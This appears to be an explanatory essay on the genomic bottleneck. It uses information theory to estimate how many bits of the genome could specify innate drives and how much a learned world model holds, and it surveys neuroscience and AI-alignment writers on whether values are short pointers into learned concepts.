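# Genome information and innate drives as an analogy for the complexity of goals in trained networks

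## What does the comparison between genome and brain claim?

The human genome, the DNA that a person inherits, is about three billion letters long, with four possible letters. It guides the growth of the whole body, but it is much too short to list the brain's connections. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, takes up about a tenth of the adult brain's volume and contains about 50 billion small neurons called granule cells. Storing a single yes-or-no fact about each of them would take about eight times the genome's capacity. Some neuroscientists call this mismatch between a small code and the large circuits that grow from it the *genomic bottleneck*. Repeated growth rules, chance and learning have to supply the detail that the genome cannot list.

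Several writers on artificial intelligence have drawn conclusions about motivation from the small size of the genome. Humans are born disliking pain and wanting food. Whatever in the genome produces these tendencies has to share a small space with the instructions for livers and bones. So the inborn part of motivation should be small, and an adult's richer concerns, such as a career, a religion or a grandchild's exams, should come mostly from learning. One can also guess that these concerns are themselves short to specify, because the brain only has to mark certain things it already represents as worth pursuing. The same reasoning can be extended to artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted by training. If a person's values are a small addition to her knowledge, perhaps a network's goal is a small addition to its capabilities.

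This argument relies heavily on the word "simple", which doesn't mean the same thing at every step. Information theory has units that help to distinguish the meanings.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

A *bit* is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so $n$ bits can pick out one item from $2^n$. A DNA letter is one of four, so it can carry at most two bits. Multiplying the number of letters by two bits gives the genome's capacity, but the genome may contain much less information than that.

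The *description length* of an object is the number of bits in its shortest description in some fixed language. In the ideal version, Kolmogorov complexity, the language is a general-purpose programming language $U$ and the description is a program $p$ that prints the object $x$ and then stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits. A million copies of the letter A have a tiny $K$, because a one-line loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a $K$ of about a million, because there is no shorter way to describe the tosses than to list them. Changing the programming language shifts $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. No procedure can compute $K$ for every object, and a file compressor gives only an upper limit. Nobody has a figure for the $K$ of a brain or of anyone's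 values, but the formulas can still be used to check which claims follow from which.

*Conditional complexity*, $K(x|y)$, is the number of extra bits that $x$ takes once $y$ is available for free:

$$K(x|y) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p, y) = x\,\}$$

The two quantities can differ greatly. Describing an elephant to an alien who has never met an animal would take pages on trunks, skin and herds, and then more pages to explain the words in those pages. For a person who has been to a zoo, the word "elephant" is enough. If that person's concepts were a numbered list of 65,536 entries, sixteen bits would identify the right one. A *pointer* is a short specification like this, which picks out a concept that a world model already contains instead of describing it from scratch.

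The elephant example comes from a comment on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay about how an AI might infer what people want. Another commenter had noted that a single direction in a language model's internal activity often tracks how good or bad something is, and took this as a sign that values are simple. The reply was that the numbers along that direction work only because the rest of the model already has some understanding of goodness, which the numbers themselves do not describe. Similarly, one number can mark "elephant" inside a model, but an alien given only that number would learn nothing about elephants.

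Now let $W$ be a *world model*, the learned knowledge with which a brain or network predicts and represents its surroundings, and let $V$ be a set of *values*, the things that an adult wants or cares about. The *chain rule* relates the cost of describing both to the cost of each part:

$$K(W,V) \approx K(W) + K(V|W)$$

The error grows only logarithmically with the quantities on the right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman cares only about elephants and that her world model takes a billion bits to describe. Adding her values might take thirty more bits, including sixteen to find the entry for elephants and a few to mark their welfare as the thing to promote. $K(V)$, the number of bits needed to describe her values to a listener with no world model, is far more than thirty, because that listener first has to learn what an elephant is.

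The chain rule works in either order, which gives

$$K(V) - K(V|W) \approx K(W) - K(W|V)$$

Having the world model shortens the description of the values by the number of bits the two have in common. So "human values are simple" can mean that $K(V)$ is small or that $K(V|W)$ is small, and someone can consistently deny the first and assert the second.

$K$ also does not account for running time. A commenter in the same discussion observed that with unlimited computation, a few bits would be enough to specify human values, because simple physical laws ultimately produced both people's experience and the inborn machinery that learns from it. This is true but not useful, because the descriptions that matter are ones that a brain or a computer could unpack in a realistic time.

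### Innate drives and the two-subsystem picture

An *innate drive*, such as hunger or pain, is an inborn tendency of the brain to treat some situations as rewarding or aversive. The *reward circuitry* is the set of genetically specified circuits that compute these drives and send training signals to the rest of the brain. Several of the writers who reason from the genome to values take their account of where this circuitry is located from *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher.

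In the chapter *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes proposes that over 90% of the human brain by volume starts out useless and becomes useful only through learning within a lifetime. He compares this *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, to an artificial network that begins training with random weights. The genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale layout, and settings such as how fast each region learns.

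The remaining part, under 10%, is the *Steering Subsystem*. It consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it works from birth. In the next chapter, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes likens its contents to the dull, specific rules in a company's tax software. One rule raises goosebumps when the body is cold. Another produces a feeling of hunger when the body is short of food and starts rewarding the cortex for getting some. On this account, a squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts and a human's learns to care about social standing mostly because different reward signals train two fairly similar learners.

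Innate drives are therefore distinct from values. Wanting to get out of debt is a value, and no circuit in the brainstem represents debt. In Byrnes's account, the wish grows out of an interaction between drives and learned knowledge. The genome cannot directly wire a drive to a learned concept. His example is a mouse that runs from an expanding dark blob overhead because the blob is often a bird. The genome can connect a built-in blob detector in the brainstem to a running-away circuit. It cannot do this with the visual cortex, because what the mouse sees after birth determines which neurons there, if any, represent such blobs. Byrnes proposes that drives reach learned concepts through learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors.

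This theory is contested, and Byrnes says he cannot tell how mainstream it is. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who accept that the cortex learns from scratch. He expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, whose tradition holds that the mind has many specialised innate modules. Others think of evolution as a kind of pretraining that would leave the cortex already useful at birth.

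Evidence from newborns could test Byrnes's account, but it is hard to interpret. The account implies that any useful behaviour an infant has not learned must come from outside the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth. Researchers have disagreed for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and even a newborn may already have learned some behaviour in the womb. Byrnes is confident mostly because he has explained many other facts by assuming the theory, which is weaker support for anyone who has not followed those explanations.

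The picture also resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a mammalian brain sits on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes concedes the likeness but rejects the evolutionary story, because he thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who champions the two-subsystem theory, still describes it in the magazine Asterisk as "far from validated in its details".

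The argument about values requires a world model that is mostly learned, but it does not depend on exactly where Byrnes draws his borders. If the cortex had many inborn concepts, the genome might attach drives to them directly, and the contrast between small drives and a large body of knowledge would be less clear.

### The argument in five steps

1. The genome carries few bits. Its whole capacity is below one gigabyte, and only part of it bears on the brain.
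2. The brain learns its world model after birth, and that model holds far more than the genome. Testing this takes an estimate of what people have actually stored, because a count of synapses only gives a capacity.
3. The inborn part of motivation is therefore small. Small here means small beside the world model. A few megabytes would qualify, and a few megabytes is several long novels' worth of plain text.
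4. Adult values are short pointers into learned concepts, so $K(V|W)$ is small. This would be false if explaining what someone cares about, to a listener with exactly the same knowledge, still took a long catalogue of habits, exceptions and trade-offs.
5. By analogy, a trained network's goal is short compared with its capabilities. If $W$ now stands for what the network has learned and $G$ for its goal, then $K(G|W)$ is much smaller than $K(W)$. A network without a definite goal would leave nothing to measure.

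The limit on inborn drives follows almost directly from the size of the genome. Nothing so direct leads from small drives to short values, because experience shapes values too. Let $R$ be everything inborn that matters for motivation, including the learning rules, and let $D$ be a lifetime of experience. If chance in development plays no part, $R$ and $D$ together determine the values, and so

$$K(V) \le K(R) + K(D) + c$$

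for some constant $c$. Since $D$ is enormous, a small $R$ puts no useful ceiling on $K(V)$. It does guarantee that $K(V|D)$ is at most about $K(R)$: for someone with a complete record of the person's life, the values add no more than the inborn part. But a world model is not a complete record. People forget most of what happens to them, and a forgotten event may have changed what a person wants without leaving a trace in what she knows. Short pointers therefore need an argument of their own.

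### Who holds which steps

The step from a small genome to small inborn drives is the most popular part of the comparison. In the December 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel wondered how so little genetic information could build an intelligence. He suggested that evolution mostly found good reward functions, and that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them take up hardly any space. (He gave the genome as 3 gigabytes, about four times too much, and the correct figure would strengthen his argument.) Marblestone agreed that the solution could be very compact. He also said that a lot of the genome's "real estate" probably goes into wiring up the Steering Subsystem, and pointed to surveys of mouse brains that find a great variety of specialised cell types there. Inborn motivation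 might then be small compared with the world model and still make up much of what the genome specifies about the brain. When Patel asked how many letters of DNA this takes, Marblestone did not know. Byrnes thinks it possible that the circuits behind human social instincts are "a frightfully complicated mess".

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that inborn circuitry is fairly simple, for a reason that doesn't depend on the genome's size. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he imagines a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the programmer doesn't know which circuits will come to encode "tree", so they can't write code that refers to those circuits. Turner thinks the genome is in the same position with respect to learned concepts, and infers that it hardcodes fairly simple circuitry instead.

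Turner later developed shard theory with Quintin Pope. It holds that adult values are collections of heuristics that grew out of crude reward circuitry and that particular situations trigger. Such a collection could take a long description even for a listener who shares the person's world model, so one can accept small inborn drives and reject short pointers. *The heritability of human values*, a critique from behaviour genetics, objects to the theory's starting point, calling shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" account that conflicts with what behavioural scientists know about the origins of values. But heritability measures how far genetic differences account for differences between people, not how many bits of information the genome supplies about values. A small change in one strong drive could produce a large inherited difference in what two people care about.

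John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, separates values from what he calls their generators. In the discussion of *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, a reader asked how his argument from the small genome could fit with the view that human values are complex. Wentworth answered that the values are not algorithmically simple, but that simple inborn generators could produce them by taking in a great deal of data from the world. In this account, $R$ is small and $K(V)$ is large. $K(V|W)$ could still be small or large, so his answer neither supports nor opposes short pointers.

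Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who also writes on neuroscience, gives the clearest statement of the view that values are pointers. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he hypothesizes that values are mainly social constructions and exist in the cortex as "linguistic pointers" in a web of associations between words. He says they are only loosely coupled to innate drives and can change and guide behaviour independently of them. If he is right, the fact that values can be described briefly has little to do with the genome's small size, and evidence about innate drives would do little to support or weaken his claim.

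None of these writers asserts all five steps, and none extends the comparison to artificial networks. That step matters because some arguments about AI risk depend on whether training favours goals that are simple to specify. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* comes close to taking it, arguing that evolution shaped human motivation through a few narrow channels and that this may make human values feasible to infer. But when asked whether the conclusion also applies to AI systems, its author replies that they are different, because people design them and any evolutionary pressure on their architecture does not act on anything like values.

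## How many bits of the genome could specify innate drives?

The human genome has 3.1 billion letters, or *bases*. Each can hold two bits, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Published estimates of this maximum differ mostly in rounding. Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019), in *Lost in translation*, put it at about 6 billion bits, roughly the content of a compact disc. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, puts it at about one gigabyte and calculates that this is at least a million times too little to list the brain's connections.

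Only part of the genome's information specifies innate drives, and nobody has measured how much. One way to estimate it is to start with the genome's total capacity, then subtract the DNA that does nothing and the DNA that does something else. The available evidence narrows this estimate only to about 60 megabytes, which covers the whole body. Another way is to guess how long a description of the drives would be, and one informed guess is about 50 kilobytes.

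### How much of the genome does anything?

Mutations occur all over the genome, but their carriers tend to leave fewer descendants when the damaged DNA is important. Biologists call this *purifying selection*. Over tens of millions of years, it keeps the important bases similar across many species while the rest drift apart. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, describes this as a strong survivorship bias. DNA preserved in this way is called *constrained*.

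*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) measured constraint using insertions and deletions, the mutations that add or remove bases. The study aligned the human genome with that of another mammal and recorded the distances between neighbouring insertions or deletions. In DNA without a function, these mutations land roughly at random, which should make long uninterrupted stretches rare, and a simple formula predicts how rare. The alignments contain far more of these stretches than the formula predicts, and the excess gives an estimate of how much DNA purifying selection has protected in both species.

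The estimate of how much of the human genome is constrained depends on which species it is compared with. Humans share about 69 million constrained bases with mice but about 111 million with horses, whose DNA has diverged less from ours. Rands and colleagues attribute this to turnover, in which stretches of DNA gain and lose functions as lineages evolve. DNA that codes for proteins hardly turns over, but about half of the other constrained DNA has gained or lost its function in roughly the last 130 million years. They extended the trend to a distance of zero, equivalent to comparing humans with themselves, and estimated that 8.2% of the genome is constrained, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%. That is 253 million bases, or 63 megabytes at two bits per base.

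The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant over time and that all DNA of one type turns over at the same rate. Rands and colleagues concede that the second assumption is only roughly true, and that overestimating turnover would make their percentage too high.

Later work with many more genomes gives figures above and below the earlier estimate. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, a paper from the Zoonomia project's comparison of 240 mammals, estimates that about 13% of the human genome is under some degree of constraint, or about 93 megabytes. With a strict threshold, chosen so that only about 5% of the flagged bases are expected to be false positives, the share falls to 3.53%, or about 25 megabytes. Both figures come from the same comparison, so most of the gap between them reflects how much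 evidence is required to count a base as constrained.

A comparison across all mammals can also miss DNA that became important recently. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* examines regulatory DNA (DNA that controls when genes are active) that is constrained in primates specifically. In a database of 141,456 people, the genes it probably controls had fewer disabling mutations than expected by chance, which suggests that selection still removes such mutations. Any drives unique to primates could depend on such regulatory DNA.

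People also cite a much larger number, 80%, from ENCODE, a consortium that catalogued biochemical activity along the genome. ENCODE counts a stretch of DNA as functional if at least one of its tests detected activity there. But a cell can copy or bind DNA without benefiting from it. Rands and colleagues conclude that deleting a large fraction of ENCODE's active DNA would not affect fitness. Constraint is therefore a better guide to what evolution has specified.

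Nobody can yet separate the constrained DNA that specifies drives from the rest. About 70 million constrained bases, over a quarter of the total, lay outside the functional categories that Rands and colleagues considered. These bases may function in tissues or at stages of development that ENCODE did not examine. At two bits each, they come to about 17 megabytes, hundreds of times the informed guess for all innate drives.

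### Why two bits per base is too generous

A constrained base matters, but more than one letter may work in that position. Cells read protein-coding DNA in groups of three bases called codons. Three bases can carry six bits, but a codon has only 21 possible meanings (twenty amino acids and a stop signal), which is $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits. The remaining capacity only allows different spellings of the same protein. Regulatory DNA has slack too, because a protein that switches genes on or off can often bind to several similar sequences in slightly different places.

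Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, turn this idea into a definition. Imagine that a population evolves many times over under identical conditions, and then that it does so again with selection switched off. Let $\psi(u)$ be the probability of ending with genome $u$ when selection acts and $\varphi(u)$ the probability when it doesn't. The information that selection has put into the genome is

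$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\,\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}$$

If selection fixes exactly $n$ bases and leaves the others to chance, $D$ is $2n$ bits. If several bases would work equally well at each of those positions, $D$ is smaller. For this reason, Hledík and colleagues expect regions under detectable selection to hold less than two bits per base, though they give no average. The 63-megabyte figure should therefore be lower, by an unknown amount.

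The compressed size of the genome does not measure how much information could specify innate drives. Compression saves space where sequences repeat, but much of the genome is partly random, and random DNA, like a record of coin tosses, hardly compresses even if it does nothing. Compression would help the estimate only after someone had removed the DNA without a function, and even then it would give an upper limit.

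The genome could also hold more functional information than comparisons between species reveal, because selection can favour a letter too weakly for them to detect, and thousands of these weak effects can add up. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of forty individuals with a thousand variable positions, each of which slightly affected a single trait. Selection contributed only about 0.088 bits at each position, but the total of 88 bits was enough to move the trait far from its value under chance alone. They conclude that DNA with no detectable constraint could hold considerable information about traits that many genes influence. Tendencies to be anxious or sociable could well be traits of this kind. So 63 megabytes is a reasonable estimate of the functional part of the genome, but the only strict upper limit is still 775 megabytes.

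### Limits on what selection can store

If natural selection were slow enough, the genome's capacity would hardly matter, because evolution would not have had time to fill it. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, revisits his 1995 result that selection on some part of an organism limits how fast the genetic information expressed in that part can increase, typically to "a small fraction of a bit per generation". At 0.03 bits per generation, a million generations could add at most 30,000 bits, so the genetic specification of any drives that evolved in that time would have to fit in less than four kilobytes.

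In a 2007 essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a related argument about how much DNA selection can maintain against mutation. Copying errors change about one base in a hundred million per generation. Yudkowsky reasoned that each harmful error must eventually cause one death, however mild its effect, because a milder mutation spreads to more individuals before selection removes it. He assumed that mammals undergo about one bit of selection per generation, the amount produced when half of a species' offspring die or fail to breed. This much selection could protect roughly a hundred million bases. At two bits each, he concluded, "the meaningful DNA specifying a human must fit into at most 25 megabytes."

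Yudkowsky then tested the argument with a small simulation, and the results didn't match. Wei Dai, a programmer, rewrote the simulation and reported that the amount of information a population could sustain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which might leave room for the whole genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to cite the calculation, but he stood by the broader view that most human DNA does nothing. His figure of 25 megabytes happens to match the strict Zoonomia figure, but this doesn't support his calculation, because his figure comes from an argument about deaths and Zoonomia's comes from a cut-off in a statistical test.

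Hledík and colleagues explain why the older limits were too strict. They measure the cost of selection by how unequally the members of a population reproduce. If $x_g$ is the share of the population with genotype $g$ and $w_g$ is that genotype's number of offspring relative to the average, the cost is

$$C = \sum_g x_g\, w_g \log_2 w_g$$

The early results held that information could grow by no more than about $C$ bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues prove a looser bound,

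$$\Delta D \le kN\langle C\rangle$$

where $N$ is the size of the population, $\langle C\rangle$ is the average cost, and $k$ is 2 when selection acts on both parents. The factor $N$ makes an enormous difference.

A helpful mutation that appears in one individual out of a hundred has a 1% chance of spreading to everyone by luck alone. Selection could guarantee that it spreads in a single generation by letting only the carrier reproduce. This would add $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, and the formula gives the same value for the cost $C$. The older limits describe selection this strong. Weak selection only makes the mutation somewhat more likely to spread, and most of the spreading happens by chance, which adds nothing to $C$. Each such mutation adds very little information, but the population gains up to $N$ bits per unit of $C$ instead of one.

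With an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, the new bound allows at most 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that comes to 600 million bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity. The old rule gave 30,000 bits for the same period. Hledík and colleagues think evolution is unlikely to have ever moved this fast, since some selection was surely strong and some later reversed.

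The limit on upkeep loosens for the same reason. Under strong selection, a population can maintain about $\ln 2/\mu$ bits per unit of cost, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate. For the mutation rate that Yudkowsky used, this is about 70 million bits, the same order of magnitude as his limit. Under weak selection, in a population that reproduces sexually, the figure becomes

$$\frac{N}{\mu\,(1+4N\mu)}$$

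For 10,000 individuals, the formula gives about a trillion bits, far more than the genome could hold. When $N\mu$ is large, the formula becomes $1/(4\mu^2)$, the same inverse-square pattern Dai reported. Real populations maintain less information than the formula gives, because genes interfere with each other and some selection is strong and inefficient, and Hledík and colleagues decline to estimate the information in any actual genome. But these limits are no longer a reason to lower the figure for human DNA, and they don't show which traits the information serves.

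### Guessing the size of the drives

The other approach is to estimate the length of a description of the reward circuitry, without reference to DNA. In an online comment on shard theory, Byrnes guessed that it would take "maybe thousands of lines of pseudocode" (informal code written for people to read), compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. He was objecting to calling this circuitry "crude", because he considers it intricate in its own way.

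To turn the guess into bits, take 5,000 lines of 40 characters each. Ordinary text is predictable enough that two bits per character is a fair allowance, so the total is

$$5{,}000 \times 40 \times 2 = 400{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

or 50 kilobytes. With 2,000 lines and one bit per character, it would be 10 kilobytes. With 9,000 lines stored as plain text, at eight bits per character, it would be 360. Patel's thousand one-line reward functions, converted like Byrnes's lines, also come to 10 kilobytes.

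| What is counted | Bits | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome, 3.1 billion bases | 6.2 billion | 775 MB | Measured |
| DNA with activity in an ENCODE test, about 80% | 5 billion | 620 MB | Activity measured, function not |
| DNA under some constraint across 240 mammals, about 13% | 740 million | 93 MB | Inferred |
| Human DNA constrained at present, 8.2% (Rands and colleagues) | 506 million | 63 MB | Inferred |
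| Only the most clearly constrained DNA across mammals, 3.53% | 201 million | 25 MB | Inferred |
| The 8.2%, allowing for interchangeable sequences | Under 506 million | Under 63 MB | Inferred, with no exact figure |
| Reward circuitry, from Byrnes's guess | 400,000 | 50 kB | Guessed |

Byrnes's guess for the reward circuitry is more than a thousand times smaller than the estimate for all constrained DNA. A large gap is not surprising, because the genome mostly specifies how to build cells, organs and the rest of the brain. But the gap also means that the size of the genome is almost no test of the guess. If the guess were a hundred times too low, the drives would take 5 megabytes and would still fit easily.

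The guess may be too low, because pseudocode is short only when its reader already knows a lot. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes imagines an inborn rule that sends out certain signals when the senses satisfy "the thus-and-such heuristics", which indicate that the body is probably leaning over a precipice. The rule takes one or two lines to write down, but the genome also has to specify the heuristics, which means growing a circuit that detects a drop from the images on two retinas. In the terms of the previous section, pseudocode measures the conditional complexity of the drives, given a reader who already understands precipices, muscles and hunger. The genome has no such reader, so it also has to specify how to build whatever the words refer to.

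The estimate also depends on the number of drives. According to Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, Byrnes expects perhaps hundreds to thousands of signals from the hardwired part of the brain to the part that learns. With a thousand signals, five thousand lines would allow only five lines for each. Byrnes's hunger rule alone also slows fertility and growth and dulls pain, and his list of its effects ends in "etc." The list doesn't explain how the brain detects undernourishment. Fifty kilobytes is possible if most signals are simpler than hunger or share machinery, but a few megabytes wouldn't be surprising.

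### Evidence from cells and circuits

The variety of cells in a part of the brain is one sign of how much the genome specifies there. A region full of specific instincts should need more specialised kinds of cell than a region that mainly needs a learning rule, which can repeat a few kinds. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues published an atlas of the mouse brain in Nature. According to Marblestone, it shows that a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if he is right that wiring up the Steering Subsystem takes a lot of the genome.

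The number of cell types doesn't convert directly into bits, however. Suppose, for illustration, that each type has its own combination of ten active genes out of 25,000. Specifying one combination takes about 124 bits, so a thousand types would take about 16 kilobytes. This leaves out the regulatory DNA that produces each combination and the rules that determine where each cell settles and what it connects to. Those rules could easily take more space than the list of combinations. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control functions other than motivation, such as vomiting and goosebumps, so some of their cell types have nothing to do with reward.

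Experiments on particular circuits link this variety to drives more directly. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant. They push a lonely mouse to look for company and to interact more when it finds some. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of hypothalamic neurons that combines the animal's state of arousal with social contact to control mating. Because these two social drives use separate sets of cells, it is less plausible that one short, general instruction such as "seek company" underlies all social behaviour, although the two circuits may still share many of the genes that build them.

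Even the tiny brain of a fruit fly has about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of hunger and other internal conditions. Each kind sends its signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's main centre for learning associations. The fly therefore has about twenty teaching signals, rather than one reward signal to be maximised across the whole brain. Twenty is far fewer than thousands, and a fly's needs are simpler than a mammal's.

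### What a difference between species can measure

Biologists can also study an innate tendency by comparing related animals that differ in it. Zador uses deer mice to argue that complex behaviour can be innate. Closely related species dig very different burrows, which vary in tunnel length and complexity. Pups raised by a mother of another species still grow up to dig like their biological parents, so the difference must be inherited.

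Even if only a handful of genetic differences turned a short burrow into a long one, burrowing itself may need many more instructions. A comparison between two species can only reveal the DNA in which they differ, so it leaves out the shared DNA behind both species' circuits for digging, for noticing the walls of a tunnel and for feeling an urge to dig.

A program that controls a digging robot might be a million characters long and contain the line "stop after 10 metres". Adding one character, to change the 10 to 100, would make the tunnels much longer. Similarly, if $A$ and $B$ are complete descriptions of the two species' burrowing instincts, the genetic differences are evidence about $K(B|A)$, the extra information needed to get from the first instinct to the second. The size of the second instinct is $K(B)$, which could be thousands of times larger.

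For the same reason, one gene with a large effect on a drive doesn't make the drive simple. Breaking a single wire can stop a car, but the length of that wire doesn't indicate how complex the car is. To estimate the length of a drive's full description, one would have to identify everything the working circuit requires, then determine how much of it could have evolved differently without disrupting the drive.

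Some of the detail could probably vary. Nachev and colleagues point to Eve Marder's work on a circuit of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic movements of the lobster's gut. Different lobsters, and the same lobster at different times, produce the same rhythm with different settings of these neurons. A genome that only needs to produce any workable setting can be much less specific than one that must produce a particular setting. If one in a thousand possible settings works, about ten bits of guidance are enough, however many bits it would take to describe a given lobster's exact setting.

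### How much of the design is in the DNA?

All these estimates assume that the design is stored in DNA, but the number of bases may be a poor measure of design. A genome needs a living egg cell to read it, proteins that fold by the laws of physics, and an environment that development can rely on. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby pointed out that evolution can leave information out of the genome whenever the world reliably supplies it. For example, children always encounter solid objects that fall when dropped, so the genome doesn't need to contain everything an adult intuitively knows about them.

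Chance also affects how the brain is wired. Nachev and colleagues note that about as many neurons die during development as survive into adulthood. They infer that the genome does not fully specify which cells will live, since otherwise the surplus would never have formed. On their account, development produces a partly random brain that feedback then organises. People with identical genomes would therefore not have identical wiring.

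The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a similar problem in the discussion of *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He described a program whose code is mostly generated at random or derived automatically from earlier code, while the programmer may correct only $K$ bits. Far more than $K$ bits of the finished program could be useful, because the corrections interact with the rest of the code. It is also unclear whether a string of about $K$ bits would be enough to rebuild the program, since the random bits matter too. Yudkowsky partly agreed, noting that when a gene duplicates and one copy drifts into a new role, the organism gains a second highly structured protein faster than a count of selected bases would allow.

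A limit does survive, but it covers less than the phrase "the brain's design fits on a compact disc" suggests. Let $S$ be the newborn's reward circuitry, $g$ the genome, $m$ the egg cell with its surrounding physics and chemistry, $e$ the environment during development and $r$ the random events along the way. These together determine $S$, so

$$K(S \mid m, e, r) \le K(g) + c$$

for some small constant $c$. For someone who already has the cell, the environment and the record of chance events, the drives cannot take more than the genome's 775 megabytes. Without the cell and the rest, the same drives might take more to describe. A genome is like a program for a very unusual computer. To run it on an ordinary one, a programmer would need a translator, and the obvious translator is a simulation of a fertilised egg, molecule by molecule. The laws of physics in that simulation might be short, but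 the starting state of the egg would not be, and the computation would be hopelessly slow.

This narrower limit is still useful for working out what evolution could have built into motivation. Any preference that doesn't come from the egg, the environment or chance has to come from the DNA, and all such preferences must share the available bits. The genome could hold a few thousand rules, or even a few million short ones, but not a separate entry for each of billions of unrelated situations that a person should like or dislike. A short rule can also rely on regularities in the world, as a baby's attention to faces relies on there being a face nearby.

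## How much information does a learned world model hold?

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores what it learns mainly in its *synapses*, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and a complete list of them would be hundreds of thousands of times longer than the genome. But the length of that list is a poor guide to how much a person has learned. Estimates based on human memory and behaviour range from about a hundred megabytes to a few gigabytes, much closer to the size of the genome.

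### Listing the brain's connections

The best-known calculation is Zador's. He takes 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand synapses each, which makes $10^{14}$ connections. Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection means picking one out of $10^{11}$, and $\log_2 10^{11}$ is about 37 bits. The whole list therefore takes

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

or about 460 terabytes.

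Zador puts the mismatch with the genome at a factor of at least a million (six orders of magnitude), which is slightly too high by his own numbers. The list is about 460,000 times longer than the one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, that he allows the genome. With the more exact capacity of 6.2 billion bits, the ratio is about 600,000. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Zador co-wrote, gives a gap of "5 to 6 orders of magnitude" for the cortex alone. The estimate is based on 10 billion cortical neurons, at least $10^{15}$ bits of wiring and a genome of roughly $10^9$ bits. Those round numbers give a factor of a million, and the exact genome size lowers it to 160,000, so the range is fair.

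The total also depends on how one writes the list, though the format doesn't change what the person knows. The order of a neuron's thousand targets doesn't matter, and a code that ignores it saves eight or nine bits per connection. If every target were among the nearest 100,000 neurons, 17 bits would be enough to identify each one. Describing each synapse in more detail makes the list longer. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) distinguishes a record of only which neurons connect from fuller records that add the location and then the size of each contact.

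Zador's calculation uses only the number of neurons and connections, so it would give the same 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits for a brain of the same size that was wired at random and had never learned anything.

Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas (2022), in *Constructive connectomics*, estimate that a naive table of a mouse brain's connections would take up at least 10 terabytes, more than ten thousand times the capacity of the mouse genome. Yet the basic wiring of a vertebrate brain forms before birth, with almost no information from the outside world. Learning therefore can't explain most of that difference, which leaves mainly repeated growth rules and chance.

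In the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, the genome has more than enough capacity to specify the wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a full table of the connections among the worm's 302 neurons would take at most 90,000 bits, while its genome could hold about 200 million.

### How precisely does a synapse store anything?

Zador's list records which neurons connect but not how strongly. Learning also changes these strengths, so their precision matters for the brain's capacity. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a natural experiment in electron microscope images of the rat hippocampus. Sometimes one nerve fibre makes two synapses onto the same branch of a receiving neuron. Both synapses have had the same signals on both sides, so a perfectly precise learning mechanism should have made them the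 same size, and any difference shows how imprecise the mechanism is. Since a synapse's size closely tracks its strength, these differences also limit how many distinct strengths a synapse could reliably have.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, take about 5 bits per synapse from this work, enough for 32 different strengths. Multiplied by $10^{14}$ synapses, that comes to $5\times10^{14}$ bits, which they round to 50 terabytes. Nachev and colleagues cite a more conservative count of one bit per synapse, or $10^{14}$ bits in total. Both totals are smaller than Zador's because they count only the strengths of the synapses and leave out the information needed to specify which neurons each one connects. Zador thinks most of the information is in these connections, since noise limits how precisely a brain can set the strengths.

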